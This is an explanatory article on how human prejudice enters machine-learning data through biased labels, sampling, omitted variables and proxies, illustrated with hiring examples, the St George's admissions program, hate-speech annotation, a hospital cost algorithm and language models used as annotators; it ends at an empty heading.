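# Human bias in machine-learning data: labels, missing variables, social media traces and the disclosure of known biases

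## What does it mean for a dataset to carry human prejudice?

Human bias in machine-learning data is prejudice, or the lasting effect of earlier prejudice, in the records from which a program learns to make predictions. In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many of these examples record human conduct, such as loan officers' decisions, managers' ratings of job applicants, or posts and clicks on a website. A program that matches such examples closely also reproduces the unfairness in them.

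By 2018, when Mitchell, Potash and colleagues surveyed the field in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, lenders, employers and advertisers widely used predictions about people, and courts had begun using them to decide whom to detain before trial. Concern about fairness in prediction is older than the technology, and since the 1960s psychometricians, who design and study mental tests, have examined whether educational tests are fair by asking how well they predict performance at school or work.

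### A hiring example

In supervised learning, every example comes with an answer, called the label. Suppose a firm has files on past job applicants and wants a program to screen new ones. The label on each file is the manager's decision to hire or reject. The features are the recorded properties of an applicant that the program may use, such as a test score. The program produces a model, which is a rule that predicts the label from the features. A protected attribute is a characteristic the decision should not depend on. United States and European law both protect race, sex, religion and disability, among others.

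| Applicant | Sex | Test score | Career break | Manager's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 85 | No | Hired |
| 2 | Woman | 85 | Yes | Rejected |
| 3 | Man | 72 | No | Hired |
| 4 | Woman | 72 | Yes | Rejected |
| 5 | Man | 55 | No | Rejected |
| 6 | Woman | 93 | Yes | Hired |

The program searches for the rule with the highest accuracy, meaning the largest share of correct predictions. A rule that uses only the test score can match at most four of these six decisions, because the manager twice treated a man and a woman with the same score differently. A rule with two cut-offs, 70 points for applicants without a career break and 90 for those with one, matches all six, so the program chooses it. The program then rejects a woman with 85 points and a career break but hires a man with the same score and no break, even though nobody wrote a rule against women. Deleting the column for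 sex would not change the model, since the career break already separates the women from the men.

Among thousands of files, identical applicants will sometimes have received different decisions, so the program has to work with frequencies. X stands for the features, Y for the label (1 for "hired", 0 for "rejected") and Ŷ for the model's prediction. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the rule that makes the fewest errors on average, which is to predict Ŷ = 1 for an applicant with features x whenever P(Y = 1 | X = x) is greater than 1/2. A model that follows this rule predicts whichever decision the manager made more often for applicants with those features.

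Training a model on prejudiced decisions can make the prejudice worse. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) models a hiring manager whose past résumé scores serve as labels. The manager marks down some qualified members of one group, say women, but never rates an unqualified member as qualified. Suppose the manager rejected 60 of every 100 qualified women, and the features distinguish women from men but not the 60 from the other 40. The most accurate rule on these labels then rejects all 100, because most qualified women are labeled as rejections. The same happens whenever the manager wrongly rejected more than half of the qualified women and the features have these limits.

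### Two meanings of "bias"

Statisticians use "bias" to mean error that runs in one direction and so, unlike random error, does not balance out on average. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US standards institute NIST, add that such error can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. In ordinary speech and most public argument about algorithms, bias means an unjust disadvantage. The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, calls this "bias of moral import", a phrase from a 1996 paper by Friedman and Nissenbaum. On Friedman and Nissenbaum's account, a system discriminates unfairly when it denies someone an opportunity or a good on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

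The hiring files can have either kind of bias without the other. Suppose a faulty answer key adds five points to every applicant's test score. Every score is wrong in the same direction, so the data have a statistical bias. But the applicants' ranking stays the same, and a model trained on the inflated scores learns a cut-off five points higher, so no one is rejected because of the error.

Now suppose that the scores are right, the files cover everyone, and the label is each person's performance at work, measured without error. Until recently the local technical college admitted no women, and because they lack that training, fewer women than men perform well in their first year. The data need no statistical correction, but a model trained on them will still favor men, and the firm will continue an exclusion that the college has ended. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias. Their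 example is crime data, which they argue would be biased in the moral sense even if crime were measured perfectly, because crime rates also depend on how a society defines crime.

The manager's decisions in the table combine the two. Every label correctly records what the manager did, but several may misjudge who could do the job, in ways that deny women jobs. Whether a label is an error therefore depends on what the firm takes it to represent. For this reason, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, avoid the common term "ground truth" and write of "target labels", which they describe as "neither objective nor necessarily representative of reality".

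An accurate record made without prejudice can still lead to an unjust disadvantage. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z waited two weeks longer than others for lessons, and Stinson reports that the overwhelming majority of them were Chinese-Canadian. Surnames are unevenly spread in the United States too, where Stinson calculates that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander in the 2000 census had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. But the same sorting did no harm at a university examination that Stinson supervised, where the hall for the end of the alphabet had the same desks and lighting as the others.

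Stinson uses the case to dispute a 2020 claim by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased, and that better data are therefore the cure. No correction to the list of surnames would have helped the Toronto pupils. The objection is sound but limited, since in many other cases the fault does lie in the records. It means that nobody can tell from inspecting a dataset whether it will do harm until someone specifies the task.

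### How prejudice gets in

Calders and Žliobaitė (2013) made an early attempt to sort those cases in *Why Unbiased Computational Processes Can Lead to Discriminative Decision Procedures*. They began from two assumptions behind most learning methods: that future cases will resemble past ones, and that the training data are a small copy of the population. They described three ways these assumptions fail, namely incorrect labels, biased sampling, and incomplete data with hidden attributes. They stress that their examples are invented, and they do not measure how common any of these problems is.

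Labels are wrong when they preserve discriminatory decisions. In one invented example, an employment bureau trains a model on appointments from a time when employers kept women out of senior posts, and the model stops suggesting such posts to women. Systematic error of this kind against one group is called label bias. Labels can also go out of date. A bank looking for wealthy customers may learn from old records that men earn more, but the gap has narrowed. According to the chapter, women earned 59 cents for every dollar earned by men in 1979 and 81 cents in 2009. Calders and Žliobaitė hold that prejudice can make labels incorrect only when they rest on human judgement, and not when they record something like the result of an alcohol test. That distinction is hard to maintain for outcomes like re-arrest, which partly measure police conduct.

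A sample can mislead even when every label in it is correct. Calders and Žliobaitė give the example of police who routinely stop young drivers for alcohol checks but stop women over 40 only on strong suspicion. Few of these women enter the data, and many of those who do are drunk. A model trained on the checks could rate middle-aged women as especially dangerous drivers. The hiring firm has a similar problem if it uses job performance as its label, because it never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same gap in lending, where a bank sees repayment data only for people it lent to.

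The most common complaint about samples is underrepresentation, where a group makes up a smaller share of the dataset than of the population the model will serve. Street Bump, a smartphone app that Stinson discusses, detected jolts during car journeys and reported them so that a city could direct road repairs. Smartphones were more common in wealthy neighbourhoods, so more of the reports came from there. Small numbers also matter because, as Žliobaitė (2017) points out in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, models are usually trained for overall performance, with no control over who bears the remaining errors. If 20 of 200 applicants are women, a model that is wrong about half the women and none of the men still has an accuracy of 95%.

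A dataset can carry prejudice through missing features and through features that reveal protected attributes. In another example from the 2013 chapter, an insurer that cannot observe driving style relies on age and sex instead, so a young man who drives calmly pays more than a woman of the same age who drives aggressively. Driving style is an omitted variable here, meaning that it affects the outcome but is absent from the data. A postal code may be a proxy, a feature from which a protected attribute, such as an applicant's ethnicity, can be inferred.

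Later papers mostly regroup these routes rather than replace them. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) uses "representation bias" for faults in the sample and "measurement bias" for features and labels that capture the intended quantity badly. It also names "historical bias", a conflict between the world as it is and the values that a model should serve. This category covers the accurate files from the town with the men-only college, which could satisfy both of Calders and Žliobaitė's assumptions and have no separate heading in their scheme. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adds omitted variables to the 2019 categories, while Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) use underrepresentation, label bias and proxies.

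### Two measures of unequal treatment

Researchers measure how much a model disadvantages a group by comparing rates across groups. Suppose the firm tries its model on 200 new applicants, 100 men and 100 women, and also gives each a month's trial to find out who is qualified.

| Group | Applicants | Qualified | Qualified and selected | Unqualified and selected | All selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
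| Men | 100 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Women | 100 | 50 | 30 | 5 | 35 |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions. With A for the protected attribute, the condition is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman).

The model selects 60% of the men and 35% of the women, a gap of 25 percentage points. The women's rate is 0.58 times the men's. Under the US employment guidelines that Schwartz and colleagues cited in 2022, a ratio below four-fifths generally counted as evidence of adverse impact.

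The equal opportunity gap looks only at people who deserve the favourable decision. It is the difference between two groups in the share of truly positive cases that the model identifies:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = woman).

Here Y = 1 means "qualified". The model finds 54 of the 60 qualified men (90%) and 30 of the 50 qualified women (60%), a gap of 30 points. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed this criterion to replace demographic parity, and the table illustrates their two objections to parity. First, the firm could reach parity by selecting 25 more unqualified women. It would then hire 60 men and 60 women, but half of the women would be unable to do the job, and the 20 qualified women the model missed would still have no offer. Second, a perfect model would select 60 men and 50 women, which violates parity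 by 10 points.

The second objection persuades only someone who accepts the "Qualified" column as a fair standard. If fewer women qualify because a college refused to teach them, a defender of demographic parity can reply that the perfect model reproduces that injustice. The choice between the measures therefore depends on the societal bias in the outcome, which neither formula can detect.

Small groups make either number unreliable. For this reason, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends that auditors use statistical tests instead of fixed thresholds. With 60 qualified men and 50 qualified women, the conventional 95% margin of error on the 30-point gap is about 16 points either way. With 6 men and 5 women and similar rates, it would be roughly 49 points, too wide to rule out that the model treats the groups alike.

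Another weakness of the equal opportunity gap is that it depends on the labels. Few firms can give every applicant a trial, so most would have to use the manager's own decisions as Y. Suppose the manager had chosen exactly the 95 people whom the model selects. Measured against those decisions, the model finds 60 of 60 "positive" men and 35 of 35 "positive" women, and the gap falls from 30 points to zero. The shortfall in demographic parity stays at 25 points because its formula does not include Y. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) similarly finds, more generally, that fairness criteria differ considerably in how well they withstand errors in labels and features. *Classification* goes further, concluding that when people cannot agree on an adequate label, it may be right to suspend the use of supervised learning.

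## How do people's judgements get into the labels?

Some labels are past decisions, like the manager's in the hiring example. Others are the opinions of annotators, people paid or asked to attach labels to examples. Still others come from an institution's records, such as medical bills, and reflect how the institution treated people even if every entry is correct.

### Past decisions: St George's Hospital Medical School

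In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected three-quarters of its applicants on the written form alone and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed, so the first screening decided most applications. Franglen hoped to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors, so he studied how he and his colleagues graded the forms and wrote rules to imitate them. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that he modified the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

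Franglen wrote his rules by hand, so this was not machine learning in the modern sense. But as in supervised learning, he used the panel's past decisions as the target and tested his rules by their agreement with those decisions.

The panel had been marking down women and ethnic minorities, and the program did the same. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that the UK's Commission for Racial Equality investigated and found that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost 3 points on average. According to the editorial, up to 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

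Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, came across the program by chance in November 1986. In a blog post, *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), he recalls asking an administrator to enter one applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, and high scores meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties the commission later reported. The administrator had raised the problem internally in 1984, but his line manager had told him to keep it confidential. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, went to the commission, which found the school guilty of discrimination. St George's then offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

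The 90–95% figure cannot establish the editorial's claim that the program added no bias of its own and only reproduced what was "already in the system". The program and the panel disagreed in 5–10% of cases, on IEEE Spectrum's reading of the figure. Sixty applicants are only 3% of 2,000, so the program could have treated minority applicants noticeably more harshly or more leniently than the panel did and still have passed Franglen's test.

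St George's was probably not the worst offender. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and the editorial called this "more worrying than reassuring" because of what it implied about the other schools. Any bias at those schools would have been harder to detect, because their assessors left no list of penalties for an investigator to read.

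### The true outcome and the recorded label

Let Y* stand for the true outcome that the school wanted to know, such as whether an applicant would do well in medical training, and Y for the label in the files. For members of group a, the files can be wrong in two ways:

α_a = P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1, A = a), the share of suitable people whom the files mark as unsuitable;

β_a = P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0, A = a), the share of unsuitable people whom the files mark as suitable.

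Label bias means that α or β differs between groups. Suppose, for simplicity, that the errors depend only on a person's group and true outcome, and let p* be the true probability of success for people in group a with features x. The probability that their files contain a positive label is then

P(Y = 1 | x, a) = (1 − α_a) p* + β_a (1 − p*).

In a hypothetical example, white and minority applicants each have a 70% chance of doing well. The panel never passes an unsuitable applicant, so β is zero for everyone, but it rejects 5% of the suitable white applicants and 40% of the suitable minority applicants. The recorded success rates are then 0.95 × 0.7 = 66.5% for white applicants and 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% for minority applicants. A model that predicts each group's more common label accepts every white applicant and rejects every minority applicant.

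More files of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The 95% margin of error on the 42% is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 minority applicants in the data and about 0.3 with 100,000. A more accurate model would not help either, because accuracy here means closeness to Y, and the best possible model would output exactly 42%. The model would still appear to work when tested on new files from the same panel.

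Errors do less harm to fairness when they are equally common in both groups. If the panel wrongly rejected 40% of the suitable applicants in each group, 42% of each group would be labelled suitable. The model would then reject many suitable applicants but would not favour either group.

If someone knows the error rates, they can undo the damage by solving the equation for p*:

p* = (P(Y = 1 | x, a) − β_a) / (1 − α_a − β_a).

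For the minority applicants this gives 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.7, the true figure. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) develops training methods that similarly correct for group-specific errors. It assumes that errors depend only on group, which is a simplification, because an assessor may be harsher on some members of a group than on others. Most techniques for making models fairer make no such correction and, as *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) points out, typically assume that the labels are correct.

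### Annotators' opinions: tweets in African American English

Website operators find abusive posts with classifiers trained on posts that annotators have rated. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets then standard in this field. Crowdworkers who saw only the text had sorted about 25,000 tweets in the first collection into "hate speech", "offensive" and "none", and about 100,000 in the second into "hateful", "abusive", "spam" and "none".

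Sap and colleagues tested whether the labels depended on dialect. African American English is a variety of English common among African Americans, though many do not use it and some other people do. The researchers used an existing statistical model, built from census data and 60 million tweets with known locations, to estimate the probability that each tweet was in this dialect. That probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

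The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets held back from training. The table gives the share of tweets that the classifier put in the category but the annotators did not.

| Training collection and category | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second collection, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

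Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, because in the first collection it was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). The classifier misclassified 46.3% of the inoffensive African American English tweets but was right about 94.3% of all tweets in that dialect, which is possible only if at most about 12% of them were inoffensive. The annotators must therefore have labelled at least 87% of the African American English test tweets offensive.

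The error rates in the table are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. If the annotators also misjudged harmless tweets, the classifier's real error rate was higher, by an amount that cannot be worked out from these data. The correlation could also have come from how the tweets were chosen. The makers of the first collection searched for tweets containing any of 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, which may have brought in an unusual selection of tweets in African American English.

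To isolate the annotators' influence on the labels, Sap and colleagues had new crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. One group saw only the text. A second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a sign of the author's race. A third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers in all three groups said whether each tweet they rated was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

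For tweets in African American English, workers in the first group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet could offend anyone. The share fell to 33.1% with dialect information and 30.1% with the prompt about race. The tweets' wording was the same in all three conditions, so the difference came from the workers' judgement. The effect on what workers themselves found offensive was weaker and was statistically significant only for the prompt about race, where "yes" answers fell from 26.9% to 18.0%.

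The experiment does not show which ratings were right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. They also did not train a classifier on the new ratings, so any benefit to a finished system was untested.

Later work supports the main finding. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes another 2019 study, in which Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found that all five flagged African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates. It also reports a 2022 follow-up by Sap's group, in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. In the notation above, those annotators made both kinds of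 error to the disadvantage of Black people.

Some successors to the 2019 classifiers behave similarly. *How AI Fails* (2025) ran toxic-bert, a publicly available toxicity model, on 10,000 samples of African American English and 10,000 of standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English samples and 0.15 for the others. The two sets differed in content, so some of the gap may reflect topic rather than dialect.

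### An institution's records: predicting cost instead of illness

Hospitals in the United States run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial algorithm. They had data that outside researchers rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, its predictions, the label it was trained to predict and the patients' later health.

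The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to produce a risk score for the next. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The label was the patient's total medical costs. By that standard the algorithm treated the groups about equally, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But their health differed. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

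The reason is that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers documented in earlier research, including transport, jobs and child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Here Y* is "needs a lot of care" and Y is "will cost a lot". Even if every bill were correct, α would be higher for Black patients, because a larger share of those who needed a lot of care had low costs.

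Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment with a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is better understood as the share that would follow if Black and white patients with the same score were equally healthy. The simulation compared the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance. Many accounts instead present the figure as the result of a better label. For example, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced it.

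A new label had a smaller effect in practice, though still a large one. The researchers trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
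| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. But the group then accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the program is meant to save money. All three labels looked defensible on conventional measures of performance.

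Doctors' involvement made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score, it would have been 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then changed only the model's label, to one that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

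### When nobody can observe the true outcome

Franglen could not have made the same repair, because St George's never saw how the applicants it turned away would have done as students, just as the bank sees repayments only from people it lent to. *Fair-OBNC* (2024), which proposes a method for correcting biased labels, notes the same general problem. Without some observations of Y*, no one can estimate α and β directly, and the correction formula is of little use.

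Offensiveness is especially hard to label because it may not exist apart from people's reactions. Paullada and colleagues describe annotation as interpretive work and criticize crowdwork platforms for treating annotators as interchangeable. Even labels for photographs depend on how a dataset's makers combine annotators' opinions. When researchers followed the original procedure to rebuild ImageNet, a well-known collection of labeled images, they got very different datasets depending on how much agreement they required between annotators.

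The simplest response to biased labels is to have several annotators label each item and take the majority vote. This corrects scattered mistakes but can strengthen a prejudice that the annotators share. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of calling a harmless tweet in African American English offensive, and a 10% chance of doing so for a harmless tweet in standard English. If five annotators vote independently, the majority will wrongly label about 68% of the harmless tweets in African American English and fewer than 1% of those in standard English. Voting therefore widens the gap between the dialects from 50 percentage points to 67.

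Comparing different types of label can be more informative than repeating the same one. The three labels for the hospital gave similar overall performance but very different shares of Black patients, which shows a developer that the choice of label decides who benefits. The comparison won't reveal a defect that all the labels share. Total cost and number of visits might share one, since both depend on access to a doctor.

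A second response is to keep the disagreement by storing the share of annotators who chose each answer, known as a soft label, instead of the majority verdict. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that researchers on subjective tasks such as hate speech increasingly treat disagreement as information rather than noise. A model trained on soft labels can predict which tweets will divide people, so that a moderator can review them. But soft labels still depend on who the annotators are. If only two of twenty annotators know a tweet's dialect, and only they find it harmless, its soft label is 90% offensive. Nobody could see why the annotators disagreed unless the dataset also recorded who gave which answer.

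The third response is to choose a measure closer to Y*, as the manufacturer did. This response has the best evidence of the three, although the new measure may contain some of the same error. The count of chronic conditions relies on diagnoses, and a person who rarely sees a doctor has fewer chances to be diagnosed. In the hospital's data, Black patients were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. If some of their illnesses went unrecorded, even the best of the three labels understated their need.

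### Language models as annotators

Researchers and companies now often use large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, to annotate data. These models can label a passage from a written instruction alone, without a crowdworker, but they have learned from human writing.

On average, these models label text much as people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders across 14 studies, testing each model against one human coder whose labels had been held back. In the studies where humans were more consistent with one another, agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models mostly differed from people on texts that people also disagreed about, which suggests that much of the difference comes from unclear texts or instructions. However, agreement with humans is weak evidence of fairness,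 because a model with the crowdworkers' bias against African American English would have agreed closely with them.

Petter Törnberg tested for bias directly in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026). He wrote 35 short texts, each with the same content in standard English and in African American English. Nineteen models from nine organizations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then answered yes-or-no questions about the texts. The table shows how much the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English, averaged over the models.

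| Question | Change in "yes" answers | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

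The largest gap, in professionalism, is also the most open to dispute, because many people use "professional" to mean "in standard English" and the model may be accurately reflecting that convention. Törnberg replies that the dialect has its own consistent grammar and that nothing in linguistics justifies the penalty. The convention also can't justify the gaps in intelligence and toxicity, where two texts with the same content should receive the same answer. The toxicity result is in the same direction as the 2019 result, but no human annotators rated Törnberg's texts, so the experiment cannot establish whether language models are more or less biased than the people they replace.

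By contrast, a second experiment found mostly small effects. Törnberg inserted first names associated with different ethnic groups into 211 short biographies that were otherwise identical, and asked 19 models 39 questions about each. Eighteen of the models rated people with Black names as more aggressive than people with white names, but the average gap was 1.2 percentage points and only one model's gap was statistically significant. Across all combinations of model, question and group, 116 of 2,964 tests reached significance. Still, the effects were consistent enough in direction to form recognizable stereotypes. For example, the models rated people with Asian names as more intelligent but less confident.

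In the names experiment, all 19 models rated people with Black and Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 and 8 points respectively. This reverses the bias found in field experiments, where real employers reply less often to applicants with minority names. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained this bias out of their models, and overcorrected, because it is well known and easy to test by swapping names. The penalty remained for dialect, which is harder for an auditor to notice. His data fit this explanation but do not prove it, since he could not see how the companies trained their models. He ran the tests between January and March 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

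So language models can reproduce annotators' errors on one cue and reverse them on another. A single model also applies the same tendency to every text, as Franglen's program did to every application, whereas a hundred annotators have different prejudices and some have none. Using several models offers limited protection, because on most questions all 19 penalized the dialect. Models may also lose the disagreement that soft labels are meant to keep. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) warns that models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may overlook cases where people differ.

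Developers also train language models on human preferences, often through a reward model that learns from people's choices between possible answers and then scores the language model's output. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on texts in African American English than on equivalent texts in mainstream English, and often gave the African American English texts lower scores. A language model trained on such scores and later used to label data could pass the error on to a new dataset.

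The usual safeguard is to compare a model's labels with human labels on a small sample. Törnberg doubts that this would reveal the biases he found, and a small sample could indeed miss them. If 15 texts in a sample of 300 are in African American English and the model mislabels all of them, its agreement with the humans falls by only 5 percentage points. Matched pairs are a more sensitive test. An auditor changes only the dialect or the name and compares the labels. The auditor can't tell from this which label is right, but can detect unequal treatment without knowing Y*. Collier used the same method at St George's in 1986 when he asked for two entries on one form to be changed.

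## What happens when a variable is missing or has been deleted?

If labels depend on a protected attribute such as sex or race, deleting that attribute from the data makes it an omitted variable, and training shifts its effect onto the features that remain. Deletion is still the simplest defence against prejudiced labels, and a common one. Researchers call it "fairness through unawareness", and it is meant to prevent discrimination by withholding the attribute from the model. Germany's largest credit bureau, Schufa, for example, leaves gender out of its scores (Hinsch 2026, *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*).

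### Where the effect of a deleted attribute goes

Linear regression shows this shift exactly. It predicts a number Y, such as pay, from a weighted sum of features, and chooses the weights, called coefficients, that make the squared errors as small as possible. Suppose that

Y = a + bX + cZ + error,

where X is a feature the model may use, Z is the variable left out, and the error is unrelated to both. A straight line also relates Z to X:

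Z = g + dX + remainder.

Here d is the slope of Z on X, which equals the covariance of X and Z divided by the variance of X, and the remainder is uncorrelated with X. Putting this expression for Z into the equation for Y gives

Y = (a + cg) + (b + cd)X + (c × remainder + error).

In a linear model, Y depends on X with coefficient b and on a missing variable Z with coefficient c, and the slope of Z on X is d. If the remaining error is uncorrelated with X, regressing Y on X alone gives the coefficient b + cd instead of b. The extra term, cd, is omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if Z has no effect on Y (c = 0) or no linear relation to X (d = 0), and collecting more data does not shrink it.

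Žliobaitė illustrates the formula with an imaginary society that underpays immigrants. This version keeps her pay rule but changes the workers. Past monthly pay is 1,000, plus 100 for each year of schooling, minus 500 for minority workers. Half the workers have 8 years of schooling and half have 16. Minorities make up 50% of the workers with 8 years and 10% of those with 16. A data scientist deletes the column for minority status and fits a model to past pay.

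| Schooling | Group | Past pay | Pay without the penalty | Prediction after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | Majority | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,550 |
| 8 years | Minority | 1,300 | 1,800 | 1,550 |
| 16 years | Majority | 2,600 | 2,600 | 2,550 |
| 16 years | Minority | 2,100 | 2,600 | 2,550 |

Past pay averages 1,550 among workers with 8 years of schooling and 2,550 among those with 16, so the model's line is 550 + 125 × years. The minority share falls by 40 percentage points between 8 and 16 years of schooling, so d = −0.05 and the formula gives the same coefficient, b + cd = 100 + (−500 × −0.05) = 125.

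The model has spread the old penalty over the less schooled workers of both groups. In effect, it replaces each worker's group with the minority share at their level of schooling. Everyone with 8 years of schooling loses 50% of the 500, and everyone with 16 years loses 10%.

Žliobaitė concludes that deletion "is likely to amplify discrimination". In this example, it lowers pay for low schooling more than it should, but it narrows the gap between the groups. Minority workers used to earn 500 less than majority workers with the same schooling. After deletion, the average deduction is 217 for minority workers and 121 for majority workers, which leaves an unjustified gap of about 95. In a linear model with a fixed penalty, the share of the penalty that persists as a gap between group averages equals R², the share of the variation in group membership that the remaining features explain. Here it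 is 19%. Since R² cannot exceed 100%, deletion cannot make this gap larger than the original penalty, though it can leave the gap nearly as large. It can also hurt people who were not penalized before, such as the majority workers with 8 years of schooling, who now lose 250.

### When nobody recorded a legitimate cause

The same formula applies to a legitimate cause that is missing from the files, but the remedy is different. Suppose the 500 was a supplement for night work, all the majority workers and none of the minority workers work nights, and shifts are not recorded in the files. The recorded data would be identical to those in the table, so no calculation on them could distinguish this firm from the prejudiced one. A regression that included group would again give it a coefficient of −500, which an analyst could mistake for discrimination. Putting group back into the model would only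 make it stand in for shifts, so the firm should record who works nights.

If night work is the explanation, past pay is the right target, and the model without group or shifts predicts it well on average. It explains 85% of the variation in pay, and its errors average zero at each level of schooling. But it predicts 450 too much for minority workers with 16 years of schooling and 50 too little for their majority colleagues. These errors cancel because there are nine times as many majority workers at that level. Least squares makes errors cancel across everyone in the data, but not necessarily within a group that the model's inputs don't identify.

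A model can also misjudge a group when a feature has a different meaning for its members. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) gives this as a reason why access to a protected attribute can make a model fairer. Suppose 90% of the applicants with a certain test score are men, and 40% of these men but 80% of the women would do the job well. Overall, 44% of the applicants would do well, so a model without data on sex rejects them all, including the women.

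Investigators who measure discrimination have a similar problem in deciding what to control for. If they leave out a legitimate cause, they may see discrimination where there is none. Jung (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, warns of the opposite mistake, included-variable bias, or controlling for factors irrelevant to the decision. For instance, an analyst who compares pay only within job grades will miss a firm's habit of keeping minorities in the lower grades. Jung's method estimates the expected benefit of each decision, compares groups only where those estimates are equal, and then checks how far an unrecorded factor could change the result. The method showed that traditional tests of discrimination can mislead when it was applied to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City.

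### Credit scores and car insurance

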